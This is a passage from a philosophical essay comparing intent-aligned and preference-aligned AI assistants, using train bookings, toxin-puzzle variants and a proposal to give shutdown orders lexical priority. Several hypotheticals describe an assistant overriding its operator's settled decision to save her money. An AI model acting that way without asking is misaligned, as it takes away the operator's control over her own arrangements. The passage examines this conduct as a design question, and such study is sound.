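Assistance games don't have to work like this. Laidlaw and colleagues note that *θ* can represent any information that encodes the shared goal, such as the tests a piece of software should pass. A designer could let it represent what the operator has decided. The assistant would then treat her order as evidence of her decision, and the coin toss would make no difference. The mathematics is therefore compatible with either aim, and it is usually a theory of preference alignment because researchers take *θ* to represent preferences. But a decision can change during the game, so *θ* would have to be able to change too. Some recent versions, such as the one in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), let the human's private information vary from round to round.

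### Orders that settle the matter

Benavoli and colleagues propose a different way to make an instruction authoritative. They want an AI system to shut down when told to, however much it could achieve by carrying on, so they give the instruction *lexical priority*. The system first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction and considers their other merits only to break ties, so no amount of money saved could outweigh disobedience.

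This suits an order to shut down, but it is too strict for a choice of train. If the evening train were €500 cheaper, the operator would at least want to know. An assistant could instead treat her decisions the way Rosie, the repair robot, treats its plans, ignoring small savings and reconsidering when a lot is at stake. It would ask her before switching trains, because the decision is hers to change.

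To do this, an assistant has to know whether she has decided. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and found that the systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from committed intentions. Such a system would treat "the morning train, I suppose" and "the morning train, please" as the same request.

Ram and colleagues also distinguish three reasons why a request may leave a detail open. The operator may not care which carriage she sits in. She may have a particular station in mind but have forgotten to name it. Or she may have no view about seats until she sees the seating plan, and then dislike most of what is left. If she has a station in mind, the assistant should find out which one she intends. In the other two cases she has no intention about the detail, so an intent-aligned assistant has to ask her or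 go by her preferences, as with the window seat.

### Three awkward requests

Preference alignment can aim at the *informed* preferences on Gabriel's list, at a person's *present* preferences (how she ranks her options now, given what she believes), or at her *lasting* preferences (those that survive passing changes of mood or temptation). Requests that resemble the puzzles about intention show how these three kinds of preference differ from one another and from what she intends.

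| Request | Present preference | Lasting preference | Informed preference | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn down the smaller reward | Take it | Turn it down | Take it, unless reflection would change her mind | Turn it down, unless she has reconsidered |
| Mix a drink from the petrol bottle | Mix it | Gin, and not petrol | Use another bottle | Use this bottle, in order to have gin |
| Book the evening train, which she was paid to intend | Neither train | The cheaper of two equal trains | The morning train, now €1 cheaper | The evening train |

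The first request comes from the woman who resolved to wait for a reward of 8 on day 13. She tells her assistant to turn down the reward of 4 on day 10. For the first eight days she prefers to wait, but when day 10 comes, she wants the 4 more. Giving her more information wouldn't help, because she isn't missing any. An assistant serving her present preferences would take the 4, while one serving her lasting preferences or her unrevised resolution would turn it down.

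If she writes on day 10 to say "take it", an intent-aligned assistant faces a harder choice. Under OpenAI's rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one, it should obey and help her break her resolution. She might have told it on day 0 to ignore any such message, but then her two instructions conflict, and defining alignment only by "what the operator intends" doesn't settle which to follow. An assistant that served her lasting preferences would protect her better against weakness of will, but it would also overrule her after a genuine change of mind. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) criticises earlier approaches for assuming that a person's preferences form a single objective whose authority never changes, and designers who aim at intentions need to avoid the same assumption.

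The man with the petrol is easier to help. His current ranking of actions matches his intention about the bottle, while his lasting, informed preferences match the purpose behind that intention. The robot can resolve the conflict by telling him what is in the bottle.

The third request is a milder version of the toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers the operator €100 if, at midnight on Sunday, she intends that her assistant book the evening train on Tuesday. She ranks the trains equally, so she settles on the evening one, tells her assistant, and collects the money. By Tuesday the morning train is €1 cheaper. She doesn't know this, and she has nothing more to gain from her intention. A preference-aligned assistant books the morning train, whereas an intent-aligned one books the evening train or asks her.

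But if she had known on Sunday that her assistant would buy the cheaper ticket whatever she decided, she could hardly have intended for it to book the evening train, because her decision would have made no difference. She would have lost €100 because her assistant was ready to save her €1. So an assistant seems able to serve its operator's preferences better if it is known for following her orders. This is Gauthier's argument about the toxin, and it has the same weakness. Once she has the money, the assistant can still do slightly better for her by buying the cheaper ticket, unless its reputation would suffer.

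The two kinds of assistant would not differ in the toxin case itself. If the billionaire asked her to intend that her assistant put the toxin in her tea, she would expect to cancel the order as soon as she had the money, so she couldn't intend it. An assistant that ignored her cancellation might make the intention possible, but the contract forbids such an arrangement.

### Preferences or the role of an assistant

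In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the "preferentist" approach, a set of four theses that includes preference alignment. They object that preferences are often incomplete and change over time. Informed preferences are a good target when someone is still learning what she wants, but they don't settle what an assistant should do when her values change for some other reason. If the assistant serves her current preferences, it may push her towards new ones in undesirable ways. If it combines her preferences from different times, it has to decide how much weight to give each time.

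Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead conform to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not presume to know what a person wants. When she faces a hard choice, it would help her make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is better. It would also respect her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and it might refuse to harm others. It would still have to learn each user's preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat that as separate from learning how to assist.

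This isn't intent alignment either, since a good assistant might decline to do what she intends. It does allow her decisions to matter in their own right. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think aiming at a single numerical reward can be reasonable in narrow contexts where people readily weigh one value against another, such as travel planning. The operator's choice of train is a simple case of this. Once she mentions the coin, the assistant knows her preferences completely, and they are neither changing nor hard to compare. It still can't infer from them which train she has decided on. So an assistant can fail to respect an operator's decision even when none of the usual complaints about preferences applies.

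*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also objects that current methods for training language models treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), if some values can't be measured against one another, the utility function that an assistance game tries to estimate doesn't exist. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently each time. A robot that assumes her preferences are complete will treat this as a mistake and may then defer to her less, although only she can make these choices.

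A preferentist can reply that incompleteness matters less than it seems, because someone who can't rank two plans can still pick one and stick to it, and she then acts as if she preferred it. That is true, but an assistant learns which plan to help with from her decision, and until she decides there is no preference for the assistant to find. A better reply is that people differ in how they like to be helped. Some want an assistant that does exactly as they ask, and others want one that uses its judgement, so what makes someone a good assistant depends on the operator's preferences after all.

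### The preference for being obeyed

That reply leads to the best defence of the collapse claim, and this defence doesn't require intention to reduce to belief and desire. Most operators prefer to have their decisions followed, because they like to be in charge of their own lives and can't plan around an assistant that keeps changing their arrangements. An assistant that overrides the operator to save her €1 has overlooked this preference. A fully preference-aligned assistant would take it into account, and so would usually do what she intends.

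The defence also puts a sensible limit on obedience. If the operator would accept as little as €5 to have a decision like this one overridden, the assistant should follow her order when overriding it would save €1, but override it when that would save €50, which she would lose if the assistant always obeyed.

But not all operators have this preference. Some would happily switch to save €1 and wouldn't mind if the assistant did it without asking. If such an operator has ordered the morning train, the two assistants still act differently. If an operator does have the preference, they act alike but for different reasons. One follows her decision because she made it, and the other because she would mind if it didn't. If she stopped minding, only the second would have a new reason to override her.

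A defender could insist that everyone who makes a decision thereby prefers the outcome in which the assistant follows it. He would describe outcomes more finely, so that "the morning train, as she decided" and "the morning train, against her decision" count as different things to prefer. Broome raised a problem about such descriptions in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, which targeted the view that no single preference is irrational but some patterns are. Suppose a man prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*. His preferences look inconsistent because they form a circle. But if "*A* when he could have had *B*" and "*A* when he could have had *C*" are different outcomes, the circle disappears. If we may always draw such distinctions, the requirement of consistency rules out no pattern of preferences as irrational.

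The collapse claim becomes empty in the same way. With fine enough descriptions, for any assistant, we can find a preference that it satisfies, even if it always does the opposite of what its operator says. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies to Broome that standard decision theory assumes a description that captures what is relevant to the person, and does not address whether that description is legitimate. This may be a fair defence of decision theory, but it doesn't help the designers of an assistant, who must choose a description before the assistant can calculate anything.

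They should count "as she decided" as part of an outcome only if there is evidence, beyond the decision itself, that the operator cares about it. For example, they could ask whether she would give up €1 to have her original decision followed. If she says no and tells the assistant to switch to the cheaper train whenever she has no preference, an intent-aligned assistant will also switch, because that is now what she has decided. But if nobody has asked her, the preference-aligned assistant estimates how much she would mind and may book the evening train, while the intent-aligned one books the train she ordered.
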